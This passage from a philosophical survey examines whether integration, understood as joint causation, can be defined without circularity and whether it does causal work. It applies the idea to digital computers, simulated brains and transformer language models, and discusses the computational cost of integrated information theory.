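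Signorelli and colleagues note that one could replace the claim that minds come first with a physicalist view and leave the rest of the explanation unchanged. The table, the cuts and the value of φₛ would stay the same, so the definition of integration does not depend on that claim.

### Bodies and actions

Embodied theories explain the mind through the body's interaction with its surroundings. Manzotti and Chella accuse them of this circle:

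1. A subject is something with a body that interacts with the world.
2. An object counts as a body only if it is the body of a subject.

Without the second statement, they argue, a washing machine would have a body, because it reacts to stimuli, takes things in, processes them, expels them and uses energy. They raise a similar objection to enactive theories, which hold that perceiving is a way of acting. The difference between an action and a mere movement seems to be that a subject with intentions performs the action. In the philosopher Alva Noë's version, a perceiver also implicitly understands how movement affects the senses, and "understands" is already a mental term.

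The charge of circularity is fair against theories that can define a body or an action only by referring to a subject, but biology can define both without one. A body could be a system that continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going, as a living cell rebuilds its membrane and enzymes. A washing machine would not qualify, because it does not rebuild its drum. An action could then be a movement that helps such a system maintain itself, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar. Manzotti and Chella are unimpressed by appeals to living organisms, because scientists long ago dismissed vitalism, the belief in a special life force, but self-repair requires no such force. Their better point is that nobody has explained why life should bring experience with it, which leaves the biological account incomplete but does not make it circular.

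*The Chimeric Self*, which builds on Manzotti's theory, similarly charges phenomenology with assuming the subject it should explain, and embodied theories with making the body a new unexamined starting point. It then describes the self as a bundle of "our perceptions", meaning objects that exist relative to our bodies, but the word "our" raises the same question. Manzotti describes a person's body as the object relative to which everything the person is identical with exists, yet he also identifies the person with whatever exists relative to that body. A stone, together with everything that exists relative to it, fits this description equally well. Manzotti can avoid the circle by allowing any object to play the body's role, but then he faces the problem of the thermometer again. If he instead identifies the body biologically, he has to admit that living bodies are special.

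### What makes an effect one

Joint causation would be circular if it rested on these two statements:

1. Several events form one whole if they have a single joint effect.
2. An effect is single if its parts form one whole.

This circularity doesn't involve a mind, but it could still leave "whole" undefined. The earlier reconstruction avoids it by requiring every part of the effect to depend on all the causes, whether or not the effect counts as one thing.

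Sánchez-Cañizares discusses a thought experiment that shows how this requirement works. A frog has one neuron that responds to prey on its left and another for prey on its right, and it jumps at whatever it detects. A large predator sets off both neurons, so the frog jumps over it and escapes. Now imagine two simpler frogs side by side, each with only one of these neurons. They also escape, because one jumps to the left and the other to the right. Both neurons fire in either case, but the single frog's leap depends on both throughout, while each simpler frog's jump depends on only one.

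Supporters of integrated information theory used these frogs to argue against reductionism, the view that a system's basic parts do all the causing. Sánchez-Cañizares replies that a reductionist can also explain the difference by considering how the parts actually interact as well as what each does alone. An account of joint causation does not have to settle that dispute, since both sides can agree that the two neurons act jointly only in the single frog.

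The requirement still assumes that it is clear what counts as an effect. In the earlier example, two lamps each add 100 units of light to a dark room. The brightness exceeds 150 only because both lamps are on, and this fact has no obvious part that depends on only one lamp. If crossing 150 is a real event, the lamps jointly cause it, even though their light merely adds. The definition therefore needs a way to tell real events from convenient descriptions.

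Pointing to a further effect, such as stopping a camera's flash from firing, is not enough to show that passing 150 is a real event. The flash's staying off would have to be a real event too, which would require another effect, and so on. Some endless series are harmless, but this one doesn't determine whether any of the events is real. The condition that each event is real if the next one is holds if they are all real, and also if none of them is.

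Manzotti would probably deny that the series has to run forward forever, since he holds that each object is both a cause and an effect and exists relative to others. Two objects might then each exist relative to the other, as two cars each have a speed relative to the other. But the cars exist before anyone compares their speeds. If existence itself is relative, "A exists if B does, and B exists if A does" is also true when neither exists.

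Another option is to stop at basic physical events, which have no parts and so need nothing to unite them. But physics may ultimately be about continuous fields, as Barrett and colleagues suggest, in which case there may be no such events. Even if there are, stopping at them would make joint causation far too common. The motion of a single ion depends on all the charges around it, so all those charges would form a whole, and a neuron's spike would be no more significant than any other disturbance.

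A scientist could also stipulate a grain, for instance by counting one neuron's firing within one millisecond as a single effect. Experiments need some such choice, and it makes the definition usable. But if the only reason for the choice is convenience, the person making it decides what is integrated, which is Searle's objection again. The stipulation needs a physical reason, as does the choice between B and D.

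Because its parts cause one another, a spike is one physical event regardless of what happens afterwards or who describes it. Raimondi describes a disagreement among philosophers who explain causation by the powers of things. Some hold that each power makes its own contribution and that these contributions compose the total effect, while others reject this. A neuron fits the first view up to its threshold, because the voltages from its inputs add, but no part of the resulting spike is due to one input alone. Once the voltage passes the threshold, channels open and raise it further, which opens more channels, and the process runs to completion. Below the threshold, it dies out. No such self-reinforcing process starts when the brightness in the room passes 150.

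On this solution, the parts of a spike form a unit because they sustain one another, which is closer to the loops of integrated information theory than to a joint effect on something else. Manzotti's general claim that a whole is whatever has a joint effect is therefore too simple, because the effects that unite neurons seem to need another source of unity themselves. The solution also doesn't help with effects that come in degrees, because they involve no runaway process. It remains unclear, for example, whether the things on a bending shelf bend it together or each bend it a little.

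## Whether integration is physical and does causal work

A non-circular definition can still pick out something that does nothing. The centre of mass of a dumbbell is an example. If the two ends each have a mass of 1 and lie 1 metre and 3 metres from a pebble, they pull on it with a combined strength of 1/1² + 1/3², or about 1.11, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If the whole mass of 2 were at the centre of mass, 2 metres away, the pull would be only 2/2² = 0.5. The centre of mass is defined exactly and without reference to a mind, but nothing at that point pulls on the pebble. Treating all the mass as if it were there is a shortcut that works well only for distant or round bodies.

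Integration might be a shortcut of this kind too. Critics have made this complaint about information, about wholes in general and about computer programs.

### Is information physical?

Manzotti and Owcarz (2020), in *The Ontological Impossibility of Digital Consciousness*, compare information to a centre of mass. They imagine a long row of dominoes that spring back up after falling, which people could use to send signals. Nothing travels from one end of the row to the other, because each tile only knocks over the next, though it would be natural to say that information travels along it. The row is useful because the last tile almost certainly falls if the first one does, whereas two events picked at random from the universe are usually unrelated.

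On this account, information only summarises such probabilities. A memory of 1,024 bytes has a capacity of 8,192 bits because it can link 8,192 independent pairs of events. A transistor is like a domino with a gate that either lets the fall continue or stops it. The falling tiles explain everything that happens, so information has no causal role of its own. Manzotti and Owcarz apply the Eleatic principle and conclude that information does not exist. Consciousness does exist, and they regard it as physical, so it cannot consist of information.

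Two years earlier, Manzotti and Chella had called the appeal to information a case of the "intermediate level fallacy". A theorist first proposes something between physics and experience, such as information, a workspace or bodily action, that is physical enough to study but vague enough to sound mental. The theorist then weakens the notion of consciousness until the intermediate level seems to account for it. In integrated information theory, they argue, the intermediate level is integrated information. Tononi points out that both integrated information and consciousness have unity, but does not explain why integrated information should be consciousness.

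They also argue that nobody could build an information detector. A balance can weigh an unknown lump of matter, but the amount of information in the lump depends on what will read it, just as the capacity of a CD-ROM does.

The charge of fallacy is fair when a theorist takes the second step without admitting it. Proposing an intermediate level is not a mistake in itself, and joint causation is one such level. The charge does not apply to Manzotti and Chella's own account because they make integration only a requirement for consciousness.

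*Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) also reports Koch and Tononi's reply that they do not use "information" in the sense used by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A straight row of dominoes, for example, carries plenty of information in Shannon's sense, but its integrated information is zero because nothing returns to the first tile. If the row is bent into a ring so that the last tile knocks over the first, each tile still only knocks over its neighbour, but the ring has some integrated information (provided that the tiles occasionally fail, as the 2025 revision of the theory requires). An experimenter could discover this by pushing tiles and holding them up, without knowing what anyone uses them for.

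Manzotti and Owcarz describe integrated information as a more sophisticated measure of correlation between past series of events. This description fits some quantities that researchers calculate from brain recordings, but not φₛ, which comes from interventions rather than records of the past.

Electrical resistance is a better comparison for φₛ than the centre of mass. Resistance is a fact about a wire, not a separate component of it, and is measured by applying a voltage and dividing it by the current. A meter for φₛ would work similarly, but it would also have to search for the right units and time step, and it would be far too slow to be practical.

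The argument is more damaging to views that treat information as a kind of stuff, and it challenges Landauer's dictum, McFadden's starting point. If information only summarises causal relations, a theorist can still state a theory in terms of those relations, as the definition of joint causation already does. But the redundancy objection remains, because a wire's resistance arguably does nothing that its electrons and atoms don't do.

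### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this kind of redundancy into a general problem for mental causes, known as the exclusion argument. Owen (2020), in *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness*, presents it as a conflict between four principles:

1. Every physical effect has a complete physical history.
2. Mental events have physical effects.
3. Those effects do not generally have more causes than they need.
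4. Mental events are not identical to physical events.

Any three of these seem consistent, but all four together do not. Owen imagines a boy called Timothy, whose mother wants him to give money in church. She wires him up so that an electric shock opens his hand over the collection plate. The money falls whether or not Timothy wants to give it, so his generosity contributes nothing to the result. If physical events in the brain are always enough to produce a movement, every intention seems to contribute nothing in the same way.

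Replacing "mental events" with "wholes" turns this into an argument against integration, much like Merricks's argument about the baseball and its atoms. Owen considers it a serious threat to integrated information theory. The theory's supporters cannot give up the second principle, because they hold that consciousness exists only if it has causal power. Identifying consciousness with a structure of causal relations doesn't obviously help, because the neurons in the structure still seem to produce the effects. Owen finds it difficult to see how supporters could escape the argument without giving up the first principle. Supporters who did so would no longer be physicalists, and would have to explain what pairs a non-physical cause with one particular body.

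### Frogs and reductionists

Grasso, Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, argue that causes remain even after every neuron has been accounted for separately. They say that people who deny this confuse causing with predicting. Suppose two neurons both copy a third, but only one of them drives a muscle. We can predict the muscle's behaviour from the other neuron, but stimulating that neuron has no effect on the muscle. Predicting each neuron's behaviour therefore does not settle what caused what.

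Their main example is the two-neuron frog described earlier. They compare it with a frog that has an extra neuron just for predators, which fires when the left and right sensors are on and the middle one is off. Someone who recognises only the causes of single neurons must say that the predator as a whole caused the extra neuron to fire, but caused nothing as a whole in the two-neuron frog, even though that frog escapes equally well. Such a person also cannot distinguish the two-neuron frog from two simpler frogs that happen to jump apart.

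The measure of causal strength for single occurrences does distinguish the two-neuron frog from the two simpler frogs. In the two-neuron frog, the firing of both neurons makes it more likely that a predator was there than if the pair were cut apart. In the simpler frogs, the cut makes no difference, so the pair's causal strength is zero.

If Sánchez-Cañizares is right that reductionists also count how the parts interact, the frog example refutes a view that reductionists don't hold. The pair of neurons does more than the two neurons considered in isolation, but no more than the two together with their actual connections. Reductionists can also regard a frog as a convenient grouping of particles rather than a real unit. Sánchez-Cañizares also asks whether integrated information produces a system's wiring or the reverse. A reductionist can accept the whole calculation and still answer that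 the wiring produces the integrated information.

His argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but he does not want it to support reductionism. He proposes a modern version of Aristotle's formal causes, in which a form at each level of nature selects one of the courses that the level below leaves open, and this selection makes the system one thing. The proposal avoids the exclusion argument by denying that the lower level is complete. It is hard to see what experiment could detect such a selection or distinguish it from chance.

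### Large units and small ones

Grasso and colleagues also claim that large units can have stronger causes than the small units that compose them. They analyse three connected groups of units, which could stand for small columns of cortex. Each group has two input units and one output unit. Treating the two inputs as a single unit with three states raises the strength of the output's cause from 0.46 to 0.56. Describing each whole group with two states instead of three raises the strength of its cause in the other two groups from 0.28 to 0.41.

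They also compare time steps. Over one small step, a group has no cause in the other two groups, but over two small steps treated as one, the strength is 0.28. A signal from another group takes two steps to reach the output because it has to pass through the input units first. A one-step test therefore cannot detect the influence, which makes the difference between the two results less impressive than it looks.

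A simpler system, with four states, shows how grouping states can strengthen causes. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those three, and from state 4 it stays there. Setting it to state 4 gives log₂ (1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits of effect information, while setting it to any other state gives log₂ (⅓ ÷ ¼) = 0.415 bits. The average over the four states is 0.81 bits. If states 1 to 3 are grouped as "left" and state 4 is called "right", left always leads to left and right always leads to right. Each then gives log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit, so the coarser description has stronger causes on average.

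But the experiment has changed along with the description. With four states, the experimenter sets the system to state 4 a quarter of the time, and with two states, half of the time. If the experimenter sets it to state 4 half of the time in the detailed description, the average there also rises to 1 bit. So the gain in this example comes from how often the experimenter chooses each state, not from any extra power in the large units. The same doubt applies to Grasso and colleagues' figures, because their measure also gives every state equal weight. Large units may still be the better guide for anyone who wants to control a system reliably.

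### Laws at two levels

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, object to the exclusion argument's first principle as a claim about causes. They argue that the equations of physics do not identify causes, so physical determination can be complete without making mental causes redundant. They call the two kinds of description the physical stance and the causal stance.

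The Dual-Laws Model is meant to show how a whole could act on its parts. Its higher level consists of neural networks, treated as mathematical functions, and a list that selects some of these functions and arranges them into an equation. Feedback then adjusts the neurons and synapses until the equation holds.

For example, suppose that network *f* always doubles its input and network *g* adds a number *b*, which can change. The list might require that the order of the two make no difference:

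*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

The left side is 2*x* + 2*b* and the right side is 2*x* + *b*, so the error is *b*. The feedback changes the synapses of *g* until *b* is zero. A different list could have changed the same synapses differently. Changing the list changes the synapses, but in the model changing the synapses does not change the list, so the list counts as a cause. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi think consciousness requires feedback of this kind and is either present or absent.

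Ohmura and Kuniyoshi hold that Kim's argument does not apply to the model. Kim considered large-scale states that small-scale states determine, whereas the neurons in *f* and *g* do not determine the list. However, some physical state must store the list, as they accept, and that state is enough to explain the change in the synapses. One part of the brain then controls another, much as a thermostat controls a boiler. The model gives a clear sense in which an arrangement can be a cause, but Kim's question still applies to whatever stores the arrangement.

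### If micro-physics explains joint effects

Supporters of joint causation can answer both Merricks and the exclusion argument by saying that the whole just is its parts acting together. This means giving up the principle that corresponds to the fourth. Micro-physics then explains why some pairs of neurons have a joint effect and others do not.

If one neuron fails in the two-neuron frog, the frog jumps sideways instead of over the predator, and dies. If one neuron fails in the pair of simpler frogs, the other frog jumps as it would have anyway. Integration therefore affects what happens, which satisfies the looser reading of causal efficacy. On the stricter reading, the whole must contribute something beyond its parts and their connections, which a joint cause never does.

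This solution is awkward for Manzotti, because the argument he and Owcarz use against information would also eliminate wholes. Suppose two light dominoes hit a heavy one, which falls only if both hit it. The two pushes explain the fall, so the pair seems as redundant as the information. Manzotti could answer that the pair just is the two tiles pushing together. But then a supporter of integrated information theory could answer that integrated information just is the way the tiles depend on one another. It is hard to see how redundancy could count against integrated information but not against the pair.

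### The program or the chip

If a whole is nothing more than its parts in their actual arrangement, we must know which parts count. For a computer that simulates a brain, they could be the simulated neurons or the transistors. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that the hardware is what counts in integrated information theory, which implies that the computer is not conscious even if the simulation is flawless. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a computer would probably break up into many small parts with little causal structure, whatever software it ran. The material is not the problem, since a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain.

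Findlay and colleagues (2024) examined a computer that stores its program in memory and simulates another system of on-off units. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, they argue that if integrated information theory is right, the computer can be functionally equivalent to the other system in every respect and still not have the same experience. Because this conclusion depends on the theory, it gives no reason to reject functionalism to anyone who does not already accept the theory.

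David Chalmers asked why the theory has this implication. The theory uses the units with the highest integrated information, so perhaps the simulated units should count as large units of the computer. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) answer in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that integrated information stays low at every level because components such as the processor carry all the influence between the simulated units.

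A computer can simulate the two units that copy each other by storing the state of A in one memory cell and the state of B in another. At each step, the processor reads both cells and writes each one's state into the other. Over a complete step, each cell's new state depends on the other's old state, as in the original pair. But the cells do not act on each other directly, and because the processor updates both, it cannot belong to one large unit and not the other.

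### Whether a program needs an interpreter

Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) rejects the program as a candidate for a different reason. He argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description". On his view, physical processes are continuous and become symbols only when a conscious agent sorts them into a finite set of meaningful states. A computer can therefore simulate consciousness by imitating behaviour, but running a program cannot produce it. An artificial system could still be conscious because of its physical constitution. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he has said the findings do not reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

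Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that gives some support to this argument. It outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The circuit is an AND gate if 5 volts means "true" and an OR gate if 0 volts does, so which logical operation it performs depends on someone's convention.

However, the convention changes only the names. Whatever the voltages are called, two inputs at 5 volts jointly cause an output of 5 volts, and two inputs at 0 volts overdetermine an output of 0 volts. Sorting the voltages into two groups doesn't require a conscious agent either, since the gates in a working computer push intermediate voltages towards one level or the other, much as a neuron either fires or stays silent. Lerchner may be right that a symbol's meaning depends on a user, but a theory of integration doesn't need to refer to meanings.

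A more extreme version of the argument is that almost any object performs almost any computation. With a clever enough code, someone could match the successive states of a rock to the steps of a program. The usual reply is that the match must also hold for inputs the rock never receives. But then whether something computes depends on what would have happened, while consciousness seems to depend only on what does happen. Campero and colleagues mention the philosopher Colin Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have been silent anyway. Joint causation has a milder form of the same difficulty, because its causes must actually occur, but whether they acted jointly depends on what would have happened without one of them.

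### The functionalist answer

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma argue that whether a simulated brain could be conscious depends on what consciousness is. They are responding to the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated hurricane is windy. If consciousness consists in a pattern of causes, a computer might contain the pattern itself and not just a description of it.

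They distinguish three relations between a machine and a computation. A machine simulates something if an observer interprets its states as representing that thing. It implements a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires for all inputs, not just in one recorded run. It intrinsically realises the computation if those states are also real divisions in the machine, which affect how it responds when someone interferes with it. The code for the rock fails this last test because its divisions exist only in the code.

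Kanai and Ma had earlier identified a machine's states by what it would do next. Two states *x* and *y* counted as the same if

*b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every possible sequence of inputs *w*,

where *b*ₓ(*w*) is the output of a machine that starts in state *x* and receives *w*. For the network that keeps track of whether it has received an odd number of clicks, one click and three clicks lead to the same state. But this method also treats a giant lookup table as equivalent to a brain that behaves in the same way. They therefore now include what happens when someone intervenes on the internal parts, and what one could measure there.

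They conclude that if consciousness depends only on this internal causal organisation, then anything that realises the organisation is conscious, including a simulation. They do not claim that present digital systems realise it. Because a feedforward twin responds differently to internal interventions, this revised functionalism is also open to the unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues directed at rival theories.

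The disagreement with integrated information theory now concerns which interventions count. In the simulated pair, changing the cell for A changes the cell for B one step later, just as changing A changes B in the original pair. The simulation has the right organisation if only the two cells matter, but not if the processor matters too, because nothing in the original pair corresponds to the processor. Kanai and Ma leave it to a theory of consciousness to specify which parts are relevant.

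Joint causation does not settle the question either. Suppose a chip simulates a neuron that fires only if all of its thousand inputs are on. The chip adds the inputs one at a time and compares the total with the threshold. The result depends on every input, so by the counterfactual conditions the inputs jointly cause it. But they act through a long chain of additions, each combining only two numbers, whereas in a real neuron the input currents flow into one cell at nearly the same time. The definition does not specify whether a joint effect must follow directly from its causes, so it leaves open whether the simulated inputs form the same kind of whole.

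### How much the objections rule out

Campero and colleagues classify objections to digital consciousness by level and degree of force. The level can be a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical implementation. A degree 1 objection denies that computation determines consciousness, but leaves open whether a digital system could be conscious. A degree 2 objection holds that digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles, and a degree 3 objection holds that it is impossible.

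| Objection | Level | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| A state represents something only if something else uses it | Algorithm | 2 |
| Computation depends on an arbitrary mapping, or on what would have happened | Physical implementation | 1 |
| Consciousness depends on causal structure, as in integrated information theory | Physical implementation | 3 |
| Splitting a computer in two would double its experience | Physical implementation | 3 |
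| Consciousness depends on the shape of electromagnetic fields | Physical implementation | 3 |

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection about splitting, someone gradually inserts insulation along the middle of every wire in a computer until there are two computers running the same program. If the program determines the experience, there should now be two experiences, although no single step seems able to create the second. If either half of each wire would have been enough to run the program, the halves were not acting jointly even before the split. Joint causation then has the strange implication that there may have been two wholes from the start.

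The degree assigned to integrated information theory is right for ordinary computers. It is too high if "digital" covers any machine built from on-off units, because the theory allows such a machine to be conscious if its units are connected in the right way.

Lerchner's paper came out after this classification. Its title suggests an objection of degree 3, but the claim that computation depends on an interpreter supports only degree 1. If programs are merely descriptions, running one can neither make a machine conscious nor prevent it from being conscious. To rule out consciousness in a particular computer, one would have to show that its physical makeup is unsuitable.

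Manzotti and Owcarz overreach in a similar way when they conclude that no computer will ever have "genuine digital consciousness". If information does not exist, consciousness does not consist of it, but the computer is still a physical object with transistors that act on one another. Manzotti and Chella were more careful in 2018, when they allowed that robots built by functionalists might be conscious, because a machine's physical structure does not depend on its designers' theory of the mind.

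## Applying joint causation to large machine-learning networks

If a machine's physical structure determines whether it forms a whole, a definition of integration has to work on machines as engineers build them. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and each prediction may take billions of calculations. It is therefore a hard test of whether a definition meets Manzotti and Chella's scaling criterion. The definition would still have to pick out definite wholes, and it would have to be possible to compute what they are.

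### Fifty-one active inputs

A unit might turn on when at least 50 of its inputs are active. If exactly 50 are active, the unit turns off as soon as any one of them does, so by the earlier counterfactual conditions all 50 jointly cause its activity. If one more input becomes active, no single input is necessary any longer. There is then no joint cause under the definition, and the 50 inputs no longer form a whole, even though the extra input also pushes the unit toward turning on.

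One repair is to look for minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets of active inputs that are enough to turn the unit on but would not be enough if any one input were removed. With 51 active inputs, there are 51 such sets of 50 inputs each. With 60, there are 60!/(50! × 10!), or about 75 billion. If every set is a whole, a single unit with 60 active inputs gives rise to about 75 billion overlapping wholes at one moment, and if only one set is a whole, nothing about the unit determines which one.

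We can avoid choosing among the minimal sufficient sets by counting an input as part of the joint cause if it belongs to at least one such set with two or more members. All 60 inputs then qualify, and they form one whole. If the threshold is 1, each active input is a minimal sufficient set by itself, so there is no joint cause, as there should be. We also don't have to list the 75 billion sets, because when the inputs are equally strong, we can just compare their number with the threshold. The drawback is that the effect no longer needs every member of the whole.

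A graded measure can show how much backup there is. For example, one can score each input as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other inputs that must be switched off to make it necessary. For a unit with a threshold of 50, the score is 1 with 50 active inputs, ½ with 51 and 1/11 with 60, so it declines gradually, whereas the simple definition goes straight from including every input to including none. However, two active inputs to a threshold-1 unit also score ½, so the score can only supplement the rule about membership.

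The measures from earlier sections do less well. The interaction contrast between two inputs is zero unless exactly 48 or 49 of the others are active, so with 60 active it is zero for every pair. The irreducible effect that Albantakis and colleagues defined is almost zero. Suppose the unit has 60 inputs and an experimenter holds 50 of them on. If a cut frees one of the 50, 11 inputs vary at random. The unit then stays off only if all 11 are off, which happens once in 2,048 cases. The 50 inputs together therefore have an irreducible effect of log₂ (2,048/2,047), or 0.0007 bits.

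### Where the whole ends

The repaired rule identifies the inputs that act together on one unit, but a network has many units, and joint causation passes along chains. Suppose *A* and *B* jointly cause *C*, and *C* and *D* jointly cause *E*. Unless there is backup along the way, *E* would not have happened without each of *A*, *B* and *D*, so all three satisfy the conditions for jointly causing *E*. The chain extends beyond the machine, because a language model's answer also depends on the keys the user pressed and the electricity the power station supplied. The keys and the electricity would therefore belong to the same whole as the model's own parts.

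Allowing only direct causes would stop the chain, but it would leave a separate small whole for each unit, none of which would integrate much. Requiring causes to have a minimum strength would also stop it, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

Synergy does not mark a boundary either. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes an experiment by Riedl with groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, the numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. The groups showed synergy on two different tests, although the agents never saw one another's guesses. If synergy were enough to make a system a single whole, ten programs that share a two-word message would be a single whole. But Riedl calculated synergy from records of the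 guesses, and a message that reaches every agent is a common cause, which can produce synergy even where the agents have no joint effect. The message itself is a joint effect of the agents, because it depends on whether their total crosses a threshold.

Integrated information theory sets boundaries by choosing the group with the highest score, and a version of this idea that needs less computation works on larger networks. *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep* cuts a network in two, adds up the strengths of the connections in each direction and keeps the smaller total. The network's score is the lowest value that any cut gives. A main complex is a group that scores higher than every larger group around it and every smaller group inside it. *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* reports that cores found this way in human brains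 match the results of electrical stimulation more closely than cores found by a method that ignores direction.

This gives a boundary without an arbitrary minimum strength. But the boundary surrounds strong two-way connections, and the earlier ring of copying units showed that such connections need not have any joint effects. A network whose signals travel only one way would also contain no whole under this approach.

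Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that in one kind of network the rule of the highest score selects a large whole in which units act jointly. The units form a ring, and each turns on if an odd number of three units (itself and the next two) were on, so its next state depends jointly on all three. If the ring has eight or more units and their number is not a multiple of three, the whole ring has a φₛ above 4 and every smaller group within it has a φₛ below 4.

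The proof covers rings of any size, but only under IIT 4.0 as first published. The 2025 revision gives zero to any system whose next state is certain, which would include all of these rings because their units never make errors. Mayeux compares the ring only with its parts, not with larger systems that contain it. The question of larger systems arises for a language model because it is connected to a user and a power station.

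### The cost of an exact answer

A rule that compares groups must examine all 2ⁿ − 1 groups in a network of *n* units. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to cut all *n* units in two. The earlier figures of 511 cuts for ten units and about 10⁹⁰ for 300 cover only the largest group. Cutting each of the 1,023 groups among ten units in every possible way takes 28,501 trials. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Even if each head is treated as one unit and the rest of the model is ignored, there are about 10⁴³ ways to cut the full set of heads in two.

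IIT 4.0 requires more cuts than this because it also allows cuts into more than two parts and distinguishes the direction of connections. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) count 150 cuts for four units and 1,061 for five, compared with 7 and 15 divisions in two. According to *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026), the search grows like *n*!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

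Each cut also requires its own calculations. For IIT 3.0, Hanson and Walker multiply about 2ⁿ one-way cuts by 2ⁿ subsets that might have causes and effects of their own, and by roughly 3ⁿ comparisons per subset. This gives about 12ⁿ comparisons for one candidate group, or 62 billion if the group has ten units. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) presents the standard software for these calculations and reports that the time needed for the full search grows as *n* × 53ⁿ. On 32 processor cores, the search took about a second for a ring of three noisy units, 16 seconds for a ring of five and 2.75 hours for a ring of seven, so going from five units to seven multiplied the time by about 600.

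The practical limit for calculating Φ is 10 to 12 units. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) report in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* that researchers have studied systems of 20 to 30 units by making special assumptions about them. Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, because these networks are all toy models whose units have no smaller parts.

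Testing for joint causation takes much less computation for direct effects than for indirect ones. Anyone who knows a unit's formula can check what its inputs do together, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of units. For an indirect effect, such as how 144 attention heads act together on a prediction, one would have to try every combination of heads, unless the network has some regularity that makes this unnecessary.

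### Approximations and bounds

Nilsen and colleagues tested shortcuts for calculating the Φ of IIT 3.0 on 2,032 random networks of three to six threshold units, for which they could also calculate the exact value. One shortcut is to try only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. Its results correlated with the exact values at more than 0.99 and were on average a few per cent too high. But the shortcut saves little time. It took 38 minutes on Mayner and colleagues' ring of seven units, and the computing time still grows exponentially with network size.

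Other measures need only a record of a network's activity and work on far larger systems, but they are less accurate. Nilsen and colleagues compared them with the highest Φ each network reached in any state. A measure called Φ*, which estimates integrated information from recordings, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with this peak, and a measure of how hard the recording is to compress had a correlation of 0.72. Many of the networks had a peak of exactly 0 or 1, and without these the correlations fell to 0.70 and 0.62. A low score was a fairly good sign that Φ was low, but a high score was a poor guide to Φ. None of the measures tracked how Φ changed from one state to the next. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) compared six candidate measures on networks of eight units and found no two that consistently agreed.

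*Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2017) uses an algorithm by the mathematician Maurice Queyranne to speed up the search for the weakest cut. The algorithm always finds this cut if the measure has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a unit to a group never contributes more than adding it to a smaller group within that group. The number of evaluations then grows with the cube of *n*, so 300 units require on the order of 27 million evaluations instead of 10⁹⁰. The first version of Φ has diminishing returns, but later versions do not, so the algorithm may miss the weakest cut when used with them.

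*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* avoids most of the computation by assuming that a system is linear and its noise follows a bell curve. For some general measures, the number of divisions to compare grows as 2 to the power 2ᵇ, where *b* is the number of bits in the system. Under these assumptions, the calculation needs only a matrix whose size grows in proportion to *b*, and an approximation from graph theory shortens the search for the weakest cut. But effects in a linear system simply add, so assuming linearity excludes the joint effects that a theory of joint causation is about.

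Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved limits on Φ without calculating it in *Upper bounds for integrated information*. A group of *K* units considered alone can have an integrated information of at most *K*², the number of possible connections within it, but groups that share units can't all reach their limits. For the ring described above, with every unit on, Mayeux proved that Φ is at least 26 million with 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ with 40. The general upper limit is far higher and grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where *N* is the number of units. We can learn almost nothing about a trained network from bounds this far apart, and the proof for the ring depends on every unit following the same rule.

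Approximation also has a limit that faster computers would not remove, because a very good model of a network can still give a bad estimate of its integration. He and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in φₛ in 400 small random networks and found 849 jumps, nearly all of which changed φₛ by at least a quarter. They also fitted model networks to 262,144 observed responses. The fitted networks predicted the originals' behaviour almost perfectly, but for 1 per cent of them φₛ was wrong by more than 20 per cent.

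### Sums, thresholds and products

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers and changes these numbers in a series of layers. We can tell from the formulas for a transformer's operations which of them produce joint effects. The table shows the outputs and interaction contrast for five simple examples with two inputs, each 0 or 1.

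| Component | Neither input | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rectified unit with a threshold of 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rectified unit with a threshold of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, *x*₁*x*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention to one of two tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A weighted sum has a contrast of zero whatever its weights. A network made only of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, so its inputs would not interact even if it had a trillion connections.

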